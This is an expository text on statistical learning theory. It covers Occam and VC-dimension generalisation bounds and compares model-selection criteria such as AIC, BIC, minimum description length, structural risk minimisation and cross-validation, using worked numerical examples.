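1. Toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the string so far is a codeword.
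2. To end on a particular codeword of L bits, the coin has to give L particular results in a row, which has probability 1/2^L. The tossing can't have stopped earlier, because no other codeword is the beginning of this one.
3. The tossing ends on at most one codeword, so these probabilities add up to at most 1.

The prefix-free condition keeps the total failure probability within δ. If every string counted as a codeword, the two one-bit strings would use up all of δ, the four two-bit strings would use it up again, and so on for every length.

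An ordinary language can easily be adapted so that no description is the beginning of another. Shalev-Shwartz, in *IML Lecture 5*, does this by adding an end-of-word symbol to each description. The hypotheses could then be all the programs in some programming language.

Now put the share δ/2^L into the bound for a single hypothesis. Since ln(2^L/δ) = L ln 2 + ln(1/δ), the result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

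R(h) ≤ T(h) + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

for all hypotheses at once, where L is the description length of h in bits. Langford calls the general form, with any shares, the Occam's razor bound. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's share of δ and so adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the numerator. *Understanding Machine Learning* rounds this up to 1, while Sutherland (2024), in *Nonuniform Learning*, keeps the ln 2.

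We have to choose the code before we see the data. Sutherland compares this to a website where programmers compete to write the shortest program for a task. By default, the site bans any language created after the contest began, because its creator could have made the whole task a one-letter command.

The bound can fail if the code is designed after seeing the results. Suppose that 2²⁰ rules, about a million, each predict 1,000 yes-or-no cases by flipping coins. Every rule has a true risk of 50%, but the best of them will typically get only about 42.3% of these cases wrong. With a code that gives every rule 20 bits, the limit on the best rule's true risk is 51.5%, which is correct. If someone designs the code after seeing the results and gives the best rule a single bit, the limit is 46.6%, which is below the true risk.

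### A 20-bit rule against a 300-bit rule

A papaya rectangle whose four limits each lie on one of 32 marks on a scale takes about 20 bits, five for each limit. A rule that predicts "tasty" inside any of fifteen such rectangles takes about 300. Suppose the single rectangle gets 10% of the training cases wrong and the fifteen get 4% wrong. With δ = 0.05, the numerator in the penalty is 20 × 0.693 + 3.0 = 16.9 for the first rule and 300 × 0.693 + 3.0 = 210.9 for the second. If the training errors stay the same as the data grow, the limits on true risk are:

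| Training cases | 20-bit rule, 10% training error | 300-bit rule, 4% training error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 19.2% | 36.5% |
| 10,000 | 12.9% | 14.3% |
| 100,000 | 10.9% | 7.2% |

The 300-bit rule has a training error 6 points lower, but its penalty is larger by (√210.9 − √16.9)/√(2m), or 10.4/√(2m). These differences cancel near m = 15,000, where both rules have a limit of about 12.4%. For smaller m, the shorter rule has the better guarantee even though it fits worse, and for larger m the longer rule does.

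### When a rule makes no training errors

The penalty is smaller for a rule that fits every training case. If a rule's true risk is above ε, the chance that it gets m independent cases all right is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to the rule's share, δ/2^L, gives

R(h) ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

The bound for a rule that makes no training errors has no square root, so its penalty is inversely proportional to the number of training cases. If the 300-bit rule had made no training errors at m = 1,000, its limit would be 210.9/1,000, or 21.1%, compared with 32.5% under the general formula.

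The number of training errors a rule makes varies by chance, a lot if its true risk is near 1/2 and very little if it is near zero. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variation possible, whatever the rule's true risk, so its bound is looser than necessary for rules that make few errors.

Langford avoids the approximation by working directly with the binomial distribution. If a rule makes k errors in m cases, the limit is the largest true risk at which the chance of k errors or fewer is still at least the rule's share of δ, which a computer can find easily. At m = 1,000, this method lowers the 20-bit rule's limit from 19.2% to 15.9% and the 300-bit rule's from 36.5% to 28.8%. For a 300-bit rule with no errors, the limit drops from 21.1% to 19.0%.

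Langford also proves that nobody can improve this version much without more information about the problem. He constructs a source in which each rule makes its errors independently of the others, so their chances of looking too good add up. For δ = 0.05, the bound then has at least a 4.75% chance of failing for at least one rule. The bound can be far too cautious when the rules overlap. For example, if every rule on the list were the same, the right penalty would be the one for a single rule.

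Langford used public data sets to compare two ways of setting an upper limit on the true risk of decision trees, which predict by asking a series of questions about each case. The first held out 20% of the data for testing. The second trained on all the data and applied the Occam bound, with each tree encoded as the sequence of choices the algorithm made while building it. The Occam bound never gave a meaningless limit, and it sometimes gave the better one on the smaller data sets, where holding out cases does more harm to training. Langford says most other bounds based on training error have been too loose to be useful on real problems.

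### Descriptions shorter than the data

The bound is worthless for a rule whose description takes about one bit per training case. A rule that stores the labels of m training cases needs about m bits. No code can do much better in general, because there are 2^m ways to label m cases, and by Kraft's inequality at most one in a thousand of these can have a codeword of m − 10 bits or fewer. For a rule with m bits and no training errors, the binomial version limits the error rate to just over 50%, which is no better than flipping a coin.

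The guarantee is therefore useful only if the fitting method finds a rule that can be described in far fewer than m bits. Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth based a theory of learning on this in *Occam's razor* (1987). They used Leslie Valiant's definition of learning, which requires a method to find a rule with low true risk, with high probability and in a reasonable computing time. They showed that any method that quickly finds a nearly shortest rule matching all the data meets this definition. Their result assumes that the labels have no noise and that the true rule belongs to the class.

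Finding the shortest rule is often impractical. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) gives the example of covering all the positive points on a chart with as few rectangles as possible, without including any negative ones. This problem is NP-hard, so computer scientists know of no fast method for solving it in every case. But a learning method doesn't have to find the shortest rule. The descriptions of its rules may even grow with the amount of data, as long as they grow more slowly than the data do.

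For example, suppose a method always finds a rule that makes no errors on its m training cases and takes 20√m bits to describe. With 10,000 cases, the rule takes 2,000 bits and the bound on its true risk is 13.9%, while with a million cases it takes 20,000 bits and the bound falls to 1.4%.

A fitting method with this property is called an Occam algorithm. In 1990, Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse for classes in which adding a list of exceptions to a rule gives another rule in the class. They showed that if any method can learn such a class in Valiant's sense, then an Occam algorithm can. The length of the rule in their construction depended on δ, and *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail, 2023) removed this dependence.

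The bound doesn't take computing time into account. The LessWrong post *Understanding Machine Learning (II)* uses the example of all predictors that can be written as a C program of at most 10,000 symbols. At 8 bits a symbol, about 11 million cases would bring the penalty down to 5 points for every such program. But no computer could search them all for the one with the lowest training error.

### Counting labellings instead of hypotheses

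No code can give every straight line in the plane its own finite codeword, because a line's slope can have infinitely many digits and there are more lines than codewords. One solution is to round the parameters. *Understanding Machine Learning* points out that a computer stores each parameter as, for example, a 64-bit number, so a class with d parameters has at most 2^(64d) members in practice. A straight boundary on the papaya chart, with "tasty" on one side, has three coefficients and takes 192 bits. With δ = 0.05, the penalty is 26 percentage points at m = 1,000 and 2.6 at m = 100,000.

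The drawback is that the result depends on the number format. Using 128-bit numbers would increase the penalty even though the fitting problem is the same.

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis found a measure of complexity that also works for infinite classes. They had their results in draft by July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. They started from the fact that two boundaries have the same training error if they label every point in the sample the same way. Even an infinite class therefore gives only a finite number of different results on a finite sample, so the number of labellings can replace the number of hypotheses in the union bound.

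A class shatters a set of points if it can label them in every possible way. The VC dimension of the class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set it shatters.

Half-planes, the regions on either side of a straight line, have VC dimension 3. Three points that don't lie on one line have eight possible labellings. Two give all the points the same label, and the other six single out one point, which a straight line can always separate from the other two. So half-planes shatter this set.

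Half-planes don't shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle of the other three, or on its edge, no half-plane can contain the three without containing the fourth. Otherwise, the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral with no inward dent. If one pair of opposite corners is labelled "tasty" and the other pair "not tasty", no half-plane can separate them, because the point where the diagonals cross would have to be on both sides of the boundary. Blumer and colleagues cover these cases in a more general proof for regions with several straight sides.

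Half-planes also can't shatter three points in a row, because no straight boundary can separate the middle point from both its neighbours. This doesn't lower their VC dimension below three, because the class only has to shatter some set of three points.

Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4, and the five-dimensional boxes from the heart-attack example have VC dimension 10.

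Once the number of points, m, exceeds the VC dimension, the number of ways a class can label them grows much more slowly than 2^m. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved that the largest number of labellings a class can give to m points is either 2^m for every m, or at most m^k + 1 for some fixed k. For example, half-planes can label 1,000 points in at most 999,002 ways, out of 2^1000 possible labellings, a number with 302 digits.

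### From labellings to a bound

The union bound doesn't apply directly to labellings, because the set of possible labellings depends on the sample, which isn't known in advance. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by imagining a second sample of the same size.

1. Suppose some hypothesis in the class has a training error more than ε away from its true risk. Its error on the second sample will probably be close to its true risk, because the second sample played no part in picking it out. So, with probability at least 1/2, its errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2, provided that m is at least 2/ε². It is therefore enough to limit the chance of such a difference and then double it.
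2. Mix the two samples together. On these 2m cases, the class produces at most G(2m) different labellings, where G(r) is the largest number of labellings it can give to r points.
3. Every way of dividing the 2m cases into a first and a second sample is equally likely. For any one labelling, the chance that a random division puts its errors so unevenly that the two error rates differ by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−ε²m/8).
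4. The union bound over all the labellings, together with the doubling from step 1, gives

P(some hypothesis has |T(h) − R(h)| > ε) ≤ 4 G(2m) e^(−ε²m/8)

If G grows only as a power of m, the exponential factor shrinks faster than G grows, so the right-hand side goes to zero as m increases. The right-hand side does not go to zero if G(r) is 2^r for every r.

These constants are larger than necessary. For half-planes with δ = 0.05, the formula gives a penalty of about 40 points at m = 1,000 and 4.8 at m = 100,000, which is worse than the penalty from counting the half-planes that 64-bit numbers can describe. Later proofs give much better bounds. The VC dimension still has the advantage that it depends only on which labellings the class can produce, not on the number format or how a classifier's formula is written.

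### One parameter and an infinite VC dimension

For half-planes, rectangles and many other common classes, the VC dimension equals the number of parameters. The family of sine curves is an exception. Each curve labels a number x "tasty" if sin(θx) is positive and "not tasty" otherwise. The family's only parameter is θ, which sets how fast the curve oscillates, but its VC dimension is infinite.

An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* suggests a proof using binary digits. When θ is 2^k × π, the sign of sin(θx) depends on the k-th binary digit of x after the point, and is positive if the digit is 0 and negative if it is 1 (as long as a later digit is 1). So it is enough to choose points whose digits spell out every labelling in turn. For three points:

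| Digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First point (about 0.061) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second point (about 0.201) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third point (about 0.334) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first eight columns contain all eight combinations of 0 and 1. Column 3 is 0, 1, 0, so θ = 8π labels the first and third points "tasty" and the second "not tasty". The same construction with 2^d columns shatters d points, for any d. This is the yes-or-no version of the problem with A cos(Bx + C).

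Counting bits leads to the same conclusion as the VC dimension here. Picking out one of the 2^d columns takes d bits, the same number as writing down the d labels. A sine curve that fits arbitrary labels this way hasn't compressed them, so the bound on its true risk is no better than the bound for a rule that stores them.

### The fundamental theorem

For yes-or-no predictions, a finite VC dimension is both sufficient and necessary for learning from any source. This is the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. It states that the following are equivalent:

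- The VC dimension of the class is finite.
- With enough data, all the training errors in the class are probably close to the true risks, whatever the source.
- With enough data, the rule with the lowest training error probably has a true risk close to the best in the class, whatever the source.
- Some fitting method achieves this, whatever the source.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's argument shows that the first statement implies the second, and the inequalities with ε and 2ε show that the second implies the third. The third immediately implies the fourth. Proving that the fourth implies the first takes a different argument. Suppose a class shatters a set of 2m points, and the source draws its cases only from these. A sample of m cases covers at most half of the points, and since the class allows every labelling, the labels in the sample give no information about the rest. So for any fitting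 method, there is a true labelling that some rule in the class matches perfectly, but for which the method's chosen rule has a true risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a set exists for every m, so no amount of data is enough. Blumer and colleagues made this connection between the VC dimension and Valiant's definition of learning.

The theorem also has a version with numbers. For a class of VC dimension d, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

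R(h) ≤ T(h) + c √((d + ln(1/δ)) / m)

where c is a constant that is the same for every class and every source. No smaller order of penalty is possible in general, because the theorem includes a matching lower limit on how much data is needed. Apart from the constant, this is the Occam bound with the VC dimension in place of the description length. If δ stays fixed and d is large, a class with four times the VC dimension needs about four times as much data for the same penalty.

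The constants make a large practical difference. Blumer and colleagues give an explicit sample size for rules that make no training errors. For half-planes, it is 1,686 cases, which guarantees a true risk of at most 10% with 95% probability. They also prove that no method can guarantee this with 26 cases or fewer, so the number needed lies between the two.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also gave a condition that is necessary and sufficient for a particular source, rather than for every source. The average logarithm of the number of labellings, divided by m, must go to zero as m grows. A class with an infinite VC dimension can meet this condition. If x only ever takes ten different values, for instance, even the sine family can give at most 2¹⁰ labellings to a sample of any size, so its training errors converge to the true risks.

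The VC dimension applies to a whole class, so by itself it gives every hypothesis in the class the same penalty. It also gives no bound for the class of all polynomial boundaries, whose VC dimension is infinite, although it is finite for the polynomials of any one degree. As with infinite lists, giving each degree its own share of δ makes the bound hold for all degrees at once, with a larger penalty for higher ones. Structural risk minimisation, covered in "How much training error to accept for a simpler model", uses the sum of training error and this penalty to choose a hypothesis.

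## How much training error to accept for a simpler model

The bounds based on description length and VC dimension add a penalty for complexity to the training error. Statisticians use several other rules of the same form, and these rules can select different models from the same data because they have different purposes.

Suppose the student with the spring now has 100 readings with a known error variance σ² = 1, and fits curves with two, three, four and five parameters. The residual sums of squares are 110, 100, 97.5 and 96.8, so the third parameter reduces the sum by 10, the fourth by 2.5 and the fifth by 0.7. To choose among the curves, the student has to decide how large a reduction justifies another parameter. Under the discrepancy principle, for example, the student would stop at three parameters, where the sum first falls to the noise level of nσ² = 100.

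### Cp and AIC: two units per parameter

Colin Mallows's Cp and Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion (AIC), both from the early 1970s, aim at accurate predictions. For a least-squares fit, the expected gap between training error and prediction error is 2p, summed over the n readings and measured in units of σ². Cp corrects for it by adding 2 for each parameter:

RSS/σ² + 2p

Here RSS is the residual sum of squares. Mallows also subtracted n, which doesn't affect the ranking.

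AIC extends the idea to any model that gives probabilities for outcomes. The likelihood of a fitted model is the probability it gives to the observed data, and AIC is −2 ln(likelihood) + 2p. If the errors are normal with a known variance, −2 ln(likelihood) equals RSS/σ² plus a constant, so Cp and AIC rank models identically. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, replaces 2p with p ln n, where ln n is 4.6 for 100 readings. Lower values are better for both.

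| Parameters | RSS | AIC (RSS + 2p) | BIC (RSS + 4.6p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 114.0 | 119.2 |
| 3 | 100 | 106.0 | **113.8** |
| 4 | 97.5 | **105.5** | 115.9 |
| 5 | 96.8 | 106.8 | 119.8 |

AIC is lowest for four parameters and BIC for three. The fourth parameter's reduction of 2.5 lies between their prices of 2 and 4.6.

The penalty of 2 per parameter is the break-even point for prediction. Suppose an extra parameter would remove an average squared bias of B per reading. It then reduces RSS/σ² by nB/σ² + 1 on average, where the 1 comes from fitting noise. As in the comparison of the line with the quadratic, the parameter improves predictions on average if nB/σ² is more than 1. At the break-even point nB/σ² equals 1, so the expected reduction is 2.

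AIC relies on an approximation that is poor when there are few readings per parameter. A common correction adds 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1), where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of readings. For five parameters and ten readings, the correction is 15, more than the 10 that AIC itself adds. AIC and Cp also estimate the error at the original inputs, which can be far lower than the error at new ones.

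Requiring a reduction of at least 2 in RSS/σ² is right for a parameter chosen in advance, but that threshold is too low for one selected as the best of many. If the errors are normal, a useless parameter chosen in advance passes it in about 16% of samples. If the student tries twenty useless measurements that are unrelated to each other and keeps the best, the reduction exceeds 2 in about 97% of samples and exceeds BIC's threshold of 4.6 in about 48%.

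### BIC and the Bayesian evidence

Gideon Schwarz introduced BIC in 1978 to find the most probable model. It approximates the evidence, which is the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over the model's parameter values and weighted by their prior probabilities. Maximum likelihood instead uses only the best-fitting values. MacKay's *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* explains why the evidence penalises flexible models without any added penalty.

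For a model with one parameter, the evidence is roughly the likelihood of the best fit multiplied by an Occam factor:

Occam factor = (range of values still plausible after the data) / (range plausible before)

Suppose a coefficient's prior range has a width of 10, and the readings narrow it to a width of 0.5. The Occam factor is then 0.5/10, or 1/20. The extra coefficient raises the evidence only if it makes the best-fit likelihood more than 20 times higher, which requires RSS/σ² to fall by more than 2 ln 20, or about 6.0. A model that needs finely tuned parameters has a small Occam factor, because only a small part of its prior range fits the data.

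BIC's penalty of ln n per parameter comes from how this range shrinks as n grows. The uncertainty in a parameter is proportional to 1/√n, so each parameter contributes a factor proportional to 1/√n to the evidence, and −2 ln(1/√n) = ln n. BIC leaves out the width of the prior, which doesn't change with n but can matter a lot in small samples. Widening the prior range from 10 to 1,000 raises the exact penalty for the coefficient by 2 ln 100, or 9.2, which is twice BIC's entire penalty for it at 100 readings.

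If the four spring models were equally probable before seeing the data, their BIC values give them probabilities of about 5%, 68%, 24% and 3%. The three-parameter model is the most probable, but only about three times as probable as the four-parameter model.

The evidence also measures how well a model predicts, but differently from AIC. It is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each measurement, given the earlier ones. In Fowlie's comparison of a quadratic and a cubic law for a falling ball, the four measurements favoured the quadratic by factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2. The third factor is the largest because two measurements roughly determine the quadratic's two parameters but not the cubic's three. AIC estimates how well a model predicts after it has been fitted to all the data, when the cubic's early disadvantage no longer matters.

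MacKay found that the evidence was closely correlated with the test error across a hundred neural networks of varying complexity trained on the same problem. The correlation was much poorer when he used an unsuitable penalty that shrank all the networks' weights at the same rate. He wrote that nobody had yet established a theoretical connection between the evidence and the error on new data.

Penalizing large weights also changes how parameters are counted. In MacKay's analysis, each parameter adds between 0 and 1 to the effective number of parameters, depending on how much the data, rather than the prior, determine its value.

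### When AIC or BIC is the better choice

AIC's penalty per parameter stays at 2 however many readings there are, so the chance of accepting a given useless parameter stays near 16%. Under BIC, this chance falls from 3.2% with 100 readings to 0.2% with 10,000. However, BIC more often omits a parameter with a weak but real effect.

The following table shows how this affects prediction when the only choice is whether to include one more parameter. It assumes normal errors and 100 readings. Each entry is the average squared distance between the chosen fit and the true curve, summed over the readings, in units of σ².

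| Size of the real effect, nB/σ² | Always leave it out | Always include it | Use AIC | Use BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.47 |
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.13 |

BIC does better when the effect is absent and worse when it is moderate. When the effect is large, the two rules perform similarly because both nearly always include the parameter.

Statisticians call the two strengths consistency and efficiency. A rule is consistent if the probability that it picks the true model approaches 1 as the data grow. It is asymptotically efficient if the error of the model it chooses approaches that of the best candidate. According to *Model Selection Techniques* (2018), BIC is both consistent and efficient in the parametric case, where one of the candidates is true and has a fixed number of parameters. AIC is efficient in the nonparametric case, where every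 candidate is only an approximation and more data justify ever larger models.

BIC is therefore the better choice if the student thinks the spring follows one of the four laws and wants to know which. For ice cream sales, where no short formula is likely to be exactly right, AIC is usually better for prediction. Consistency is a large-sample property, though, and *A Prediction Divergence Criterion for Model Selection* (2015) warns that in finite samples, consistent rules may choose models that are too small and so predict worse.

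No rule can combine consistency with the best possible worst-case rate of improvement in prediction error, but a rule can still adapt to the situation. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index, computed from the data, that statisticians can use to choose between BIC and AIC. The index grows without limit in the parametric case and approaches 1 in a typical nonparametric one.

### Two-part description length

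The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, treats model choice as a problem of data compression. The best model is the one that gives the shortest total message, where the message first describes the model and then the data with the model's help:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

With an ideal code, the second part is −ln(likelihood) nats long, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. For the spring readings, this length is RSS/2σ² plus a constant. The first part includes the parameters, each written with only as many digits as the data justify. Because the uncertainty in a parameter is proportional to 1/√n, each parameter takes about ½ ln n nats plus a constant. Doubling the total gives RSS/σ² + p ln n, which is BIC again, apart from the constants.

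Unlike BIC, a description length can also include the form of an equation. This is useful in symbolic regression, where a computer searches for both a formula and its parameters. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, generates every formula of up to about ten symbols that can be built from a chosen set of operations. A formula of k symbols, of which n are distinct, takes k ln n nats to describe, and its parameters add to this. A parameter with a value of 2 and a standard error of 0.01 adds about 4.7 nats, and four times as much data would add another 0.7.

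Desmond applied the method to measurements of how fast the universe has expanded at different times. The standard model of cosmology predicts the Friedmann equation, which has two free parameters. On 32 measurements based on the ages of galaxies, 38 formulas had a shorter description length than the Friedmann equation. The best was H² = θ(1 + z)², where H is the expansion rate, θ is a parameter and z is the redshift, which indicates how long ago the light left its source. Its description length was 7.12 nats shorter, a probability ratio of about 1,240. On 1,590 supernovae, the best was a different simple formula, which was 4.91 nats shorter, a ratio of 136.

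Desmond doesn't conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong, because the winning formulas behave much like it over the range of the data. Their advantage comes from being shorter, since the complexity terms dominate the total when data are limited. A test on galaxies supports this explanation. Desmond's method gave the highest rank to formulas with a certain behaviour at low accelerations, but it did the same on artificial data generated from a law that behaves differently there.

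The results also depend on the code. There are effectively only three measured numbers for the energy of the field thought to have driven the very rapid expansion of the early universe. With one code, the shortest formula was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), where φ is the strength of the field, and Desmond thinks it is unlikely to come from a sensible physical theory. A code based on formulas already in the physics literature led to more plausible ones, such as θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²). The web page *The Minimum Description Length Principle (MDL)* gives two reasons for doubt: the choice of code, and that it isn't clear whether the method does much better in practice than other penalties.

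Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, compared selection criteria on seven invented problems, each with a known formula and 100 noisy training points. For each problem they produced 100 altered formulas that fitted the training data better than the true one. They ranked the formulas by each criterion and recorded where the true one placed.

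| Criterion | Average rank of the true formula |
|---|---|
| Description length | 5.1 |
| BIC | 6.0 |
| AIC with the small-sample correction | 7.4 |
| AIC | 8.9 |
| Training error alone | 61.7 |

Description length also gave the lowest or nearly the lowest error on new data in six of the seven problems when only the top few formulas counted. The design favours strong penalties, however, because every rival formula fitted the training data better than the true one, so a rule could hardly do worse by being too strict. Soltani and colleagues also supplied the true noise level, which is rarely known. They contrast their results with an earlier comparison on 20 real data sets, in which no criterion was reliable: criteria that emphasised accuracy often led to overfitting, and those that emphasised simplicity led to models that were too simple.

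### Structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation, which comes from Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work, aims at a guarantee on true risk. It doesn't require a known noise level or a true model among the candidates, but it does assume independent cases from one source. The procedure has three steps:

1. Before seeing the data, divide the hypotheses into classes and, as with an infinite list, give class k a share wₖ of the failure probability δ. Sutherland suggests 6/(π²k²), which gives 61% to the first class, 15% to the second and 7% to the third.
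2. Find the hypothesis with the lowest training error in each class.
3. Add the penalty εₖ(m, wₖδ), which is the class's usual penalty with wₖδ as its failure probability, and choose the hypothesis with the smallest sum.

Suppose class k consists of papaya rules with k rectangles, at 20 bits per rectangle, and δ is 0.05. Suppose also that the lowest training errors are the same for both sample sizes:

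| Rectangles | Training error | Limit on true risk, m = 1,000 | Limit on true risk, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | **19.3%** | 12.9% |
| 2 | 7% | 19.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 6% | 21.4% | **10.9%** |
| 4 | 5.7% | 23.3% | 11.3% |

The search can stop at five rectangles, even though there are infinitely many classes. With 1,000 cases, the penalty for five rectangles is 19.5 points, which is already more than the best total, and the penalty only increases with more rectangles.

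The main theorem about this method is an oracle inequality, so called because it compares the method with someone who knew in advance which class to use. For any hypothesis h in class k, fixed before the data are seen, the chosen hypothesis ĥ satisfies

R(ĥ) ≤ R(h) + εₖ(m, wₖδ) + √(ln(1/δ′) / 2m)

with probability at least 1 − δ − δ′. The proof is short. The true risk of ĥ is at most its training error plus its penalty, because the bound holds for all classes at once. This sum is at most the corresponding sum for h, because ĥ has the smallest. Finally, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the training error of h can be above its true risk.

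Not knowing the right class adds little to the penalty. For three rectangles and 1,000 cases, the share w₃ raises it from 14.9 to 15.4 points.

Sutherland applies the method to linear classifiers, sorting them into classes by the size of their weights and doubling the size limit from each class to the next. The penalty is then roughly proportional to the size of the weights. Minimising the training error plus this penalty is close to standard regularised logistic regression, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the weights to the training error.

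The method's weakness is that its penalty comes from an upper limit. Sutherland points out that a loose limit biases the method towards models that are too simple, so its performance depends on how good the available mathematics is. For the 20-bit papaya rule at m = 1,000, the Occam penalty is 9.18 percentage points, and a 21st bit raises it to 9.37. The extra bit therefore has to remove about 1.9 training mistakes per thousand cases to lower the limit. For the 300-bit rule, an extra bit has to remove only about 0.5, because the square root in the penalty grows more slowly as bits are added.

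### Cross-validation and the one-standard-error rule

Cross-validation estimates prediction error directly. A common version divides the data into ten equal parts, fits each model on nine of them and measures its error on the remaining one. It does this ten times, testing on a different part each time, and selects the model with the lowest average error.

Cross-validation doesn't need an estimate of the noise variance, a likelihood or a count of parameters, so it works for almost any fitting procedure. Unlike Cp, it also tests models at inputs they were not fitted to. But it takes many more fits, and each fit uses only part of the data.

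With least squares, you can calculate the errors from leaving out one reading at a time without any extra fits. If every reading has the same influence on the curve, the sum of squared errors on the omitted readings is exactly RSS/(1 − p/n)². For the four spring models this gives 114.5, 106.3, 105.8 and 107.3, so the four-parameter model has the lowest value, as it does under AIC. The two methods agree because the formula is close to RSS × (1 + 2p/n) when p is much smaller than n, and if RSS/n is close to σ², this is about RSS + 2pσ².

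The lowest cross-validation error is often so close to the other models' errors that chance could explain the difference. Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone therefore used a one-standard-error rule for decision trees in 1984. It selects the simplest model whose cross-validation error is within one standard error of the lowest.

For the spring, the lowest error is 1.058 per reading. If the errors are normal, its standard error is about 0.15, so any model below about 1.21 qualifies. The straight line, at 1.145, is the simplest of these. But the third parameter reduced RSS by 10, and if the parameter were useless, a reduction that large would occur in only about one in 600 samples.

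The one-standard-error rule fails here because the standard error describes the uncertainty in one model's error. Most of that uncertainty comes from noise in the readings, which affects all four models alike and largely cancels when we compare them. The standard error of the difference between two models' errors would be a better measure. The rule makes more sense for someone who values simplicity for its own sake and will accept somewhat worse predictions.

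### Three rules on the same problem

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, compared three of these approaches on a problem with a known answer. They divided the line from 0 to 1 into 100 equal intervals with alternating labels, 0 and 1. They drew random points and flipped each label with a fixed probability, the noise rate. Class d contained all rules whose label changes at most d times along the line, and an exact algorithm found the rule with the lowest training error in each class. Each approach only had to choose d, ideally about 100. Each reported result was an average over ten trials.

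For Vapnik's penalty, Kearns and colleagues used a version of structural risk minimisation. They dropped a logarithmic factor from it because the original version was not competitive. Their description length counted the bits needed to list where the rule's label changes and which training points it gets wrong. For cross-validation, they held out 10% of the data once.

With a noise rate of 20%, the best method depended on the sample size:

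| Training points | Lowest error | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1,000 | Description length | Vapnik's penalty allowed too few changes |
| About 1,000 to 2,500 | Vapnik's penalty | Description length led to fitting all the noise |
| Above about 2,500 | All three similar | Cross-validation slightly worse |

Vapnik's penalty was too high for small samples. With 500 points, it led to a rule with only about 40 changes. The number of changes reached 100 at about 1,500 points.

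Description length had the opposite problem. Until the sample was large, minimizing it gave the shortest rule that matched every training label, including the wrong ones. At this noise rate, such a rule has about 0.32m + 36 changes for m points. For 2,000 points that is 676 changes, and the total message is about 0.92 bits per point by the formulas of Kearns and colleagues. The message for the rule with 100 changes is longer, at about 1.01 bits per point, because it has to list the 20% of labels the rule gets wrong. With 4,000 points, the message for the 100-change rule is the shorter one, at 0.89 bits per point against 0.91. More noise extends the problem to larger samples, and at a rate of 40%, minimizing description length still fit the noise with 15,000 points. Without noise, all three methods did about equally well.

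Cross-validation was close to the best method at every sample size, though never the best. It approached 100 changes faster than Vapnik's penalty did and overshot much less than description length did. Because it never settled exactly on 100, its error was slightly higher in large samples.

Adjusting the penalties didn't help overall. Halving Vapnik's penalty improved the results for small samples but caused overfitting at some larger sample sizes. Raising the description-length penalty on changes by a quarter kept the number of changes at zero until there were nearly 2,000 points.

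Kearns and colleagues also proved, by constructing two problems, that no rule based only on training error and complexity can work well on every problem. In the first, the labels are pure noise around a constant, so the training error falls steadily with complexity although there is nothing to learn. In the second, the training error barely changes until the model class is large enough to contain the true function, and then drops to zero. Any complexity penalty that works well on one does badly on the other, but cross-validation succeeds on both.

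Their guarantee for cross-validation says that its true risk is at most that of any other method trained only on the data left after the test cases are set aside, plus a term for the uncertainty of the test. The guarantee is weak if the true risk drops sharply just before the training set reaches the full sample size, because training on the held-out cases would then have greatly reduced the risk.

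The experiment covers one simple problem, and Kearns and colleagues note that a different code might have done better. It is still good evidence that the best penalty for complexity depends on the noise and the sample size.

### Why the price should fall as data accumulate

The price per case falls with more data under all the penalties discussed so far. The figures for the Occam bound are for rules of about 20 bits:

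| Cases | AIC, squared error per parameter | BIC, squared error per parameter | Occam bound, error rate per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.020σ² | 0.046σ² | 0.60 points |
| 1,000 | 0.0020σ² | 0.0069σ² | 0.19 points |
| 10,000 | 0.0002σ² | 0.0009σ² | 0.06 points |

A real effect improves the fit for every case, while fitting noise with one parameter reduces RSS by about σ² in total, however many cases there are. For the bent spring with B = 0.05 and σ² = 1, including the bend reduces RSS by 1.5 on average with 10 readings, by 6 with 100 and by 51 with 1,000. The quadratic predicts better than the line from about 20 readings on, which is also where the average reduction passes AIC's penalty of 2. The reduction passes BIC's penalty only at about 63 readings, so between about 20 and 63 readings BIC usually favours the line although the quadratic would predict better on average.

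If the penalty for each extra parameter grew in proportion to the number of cases, small real effects would stay out of the model however much data we collected. If the penalty stays fixed, as with AIC, useless parameters keep entering the model at a constant rate. BIC avoids both problems because its penalty grows, but much more slowly than the number of cases does.

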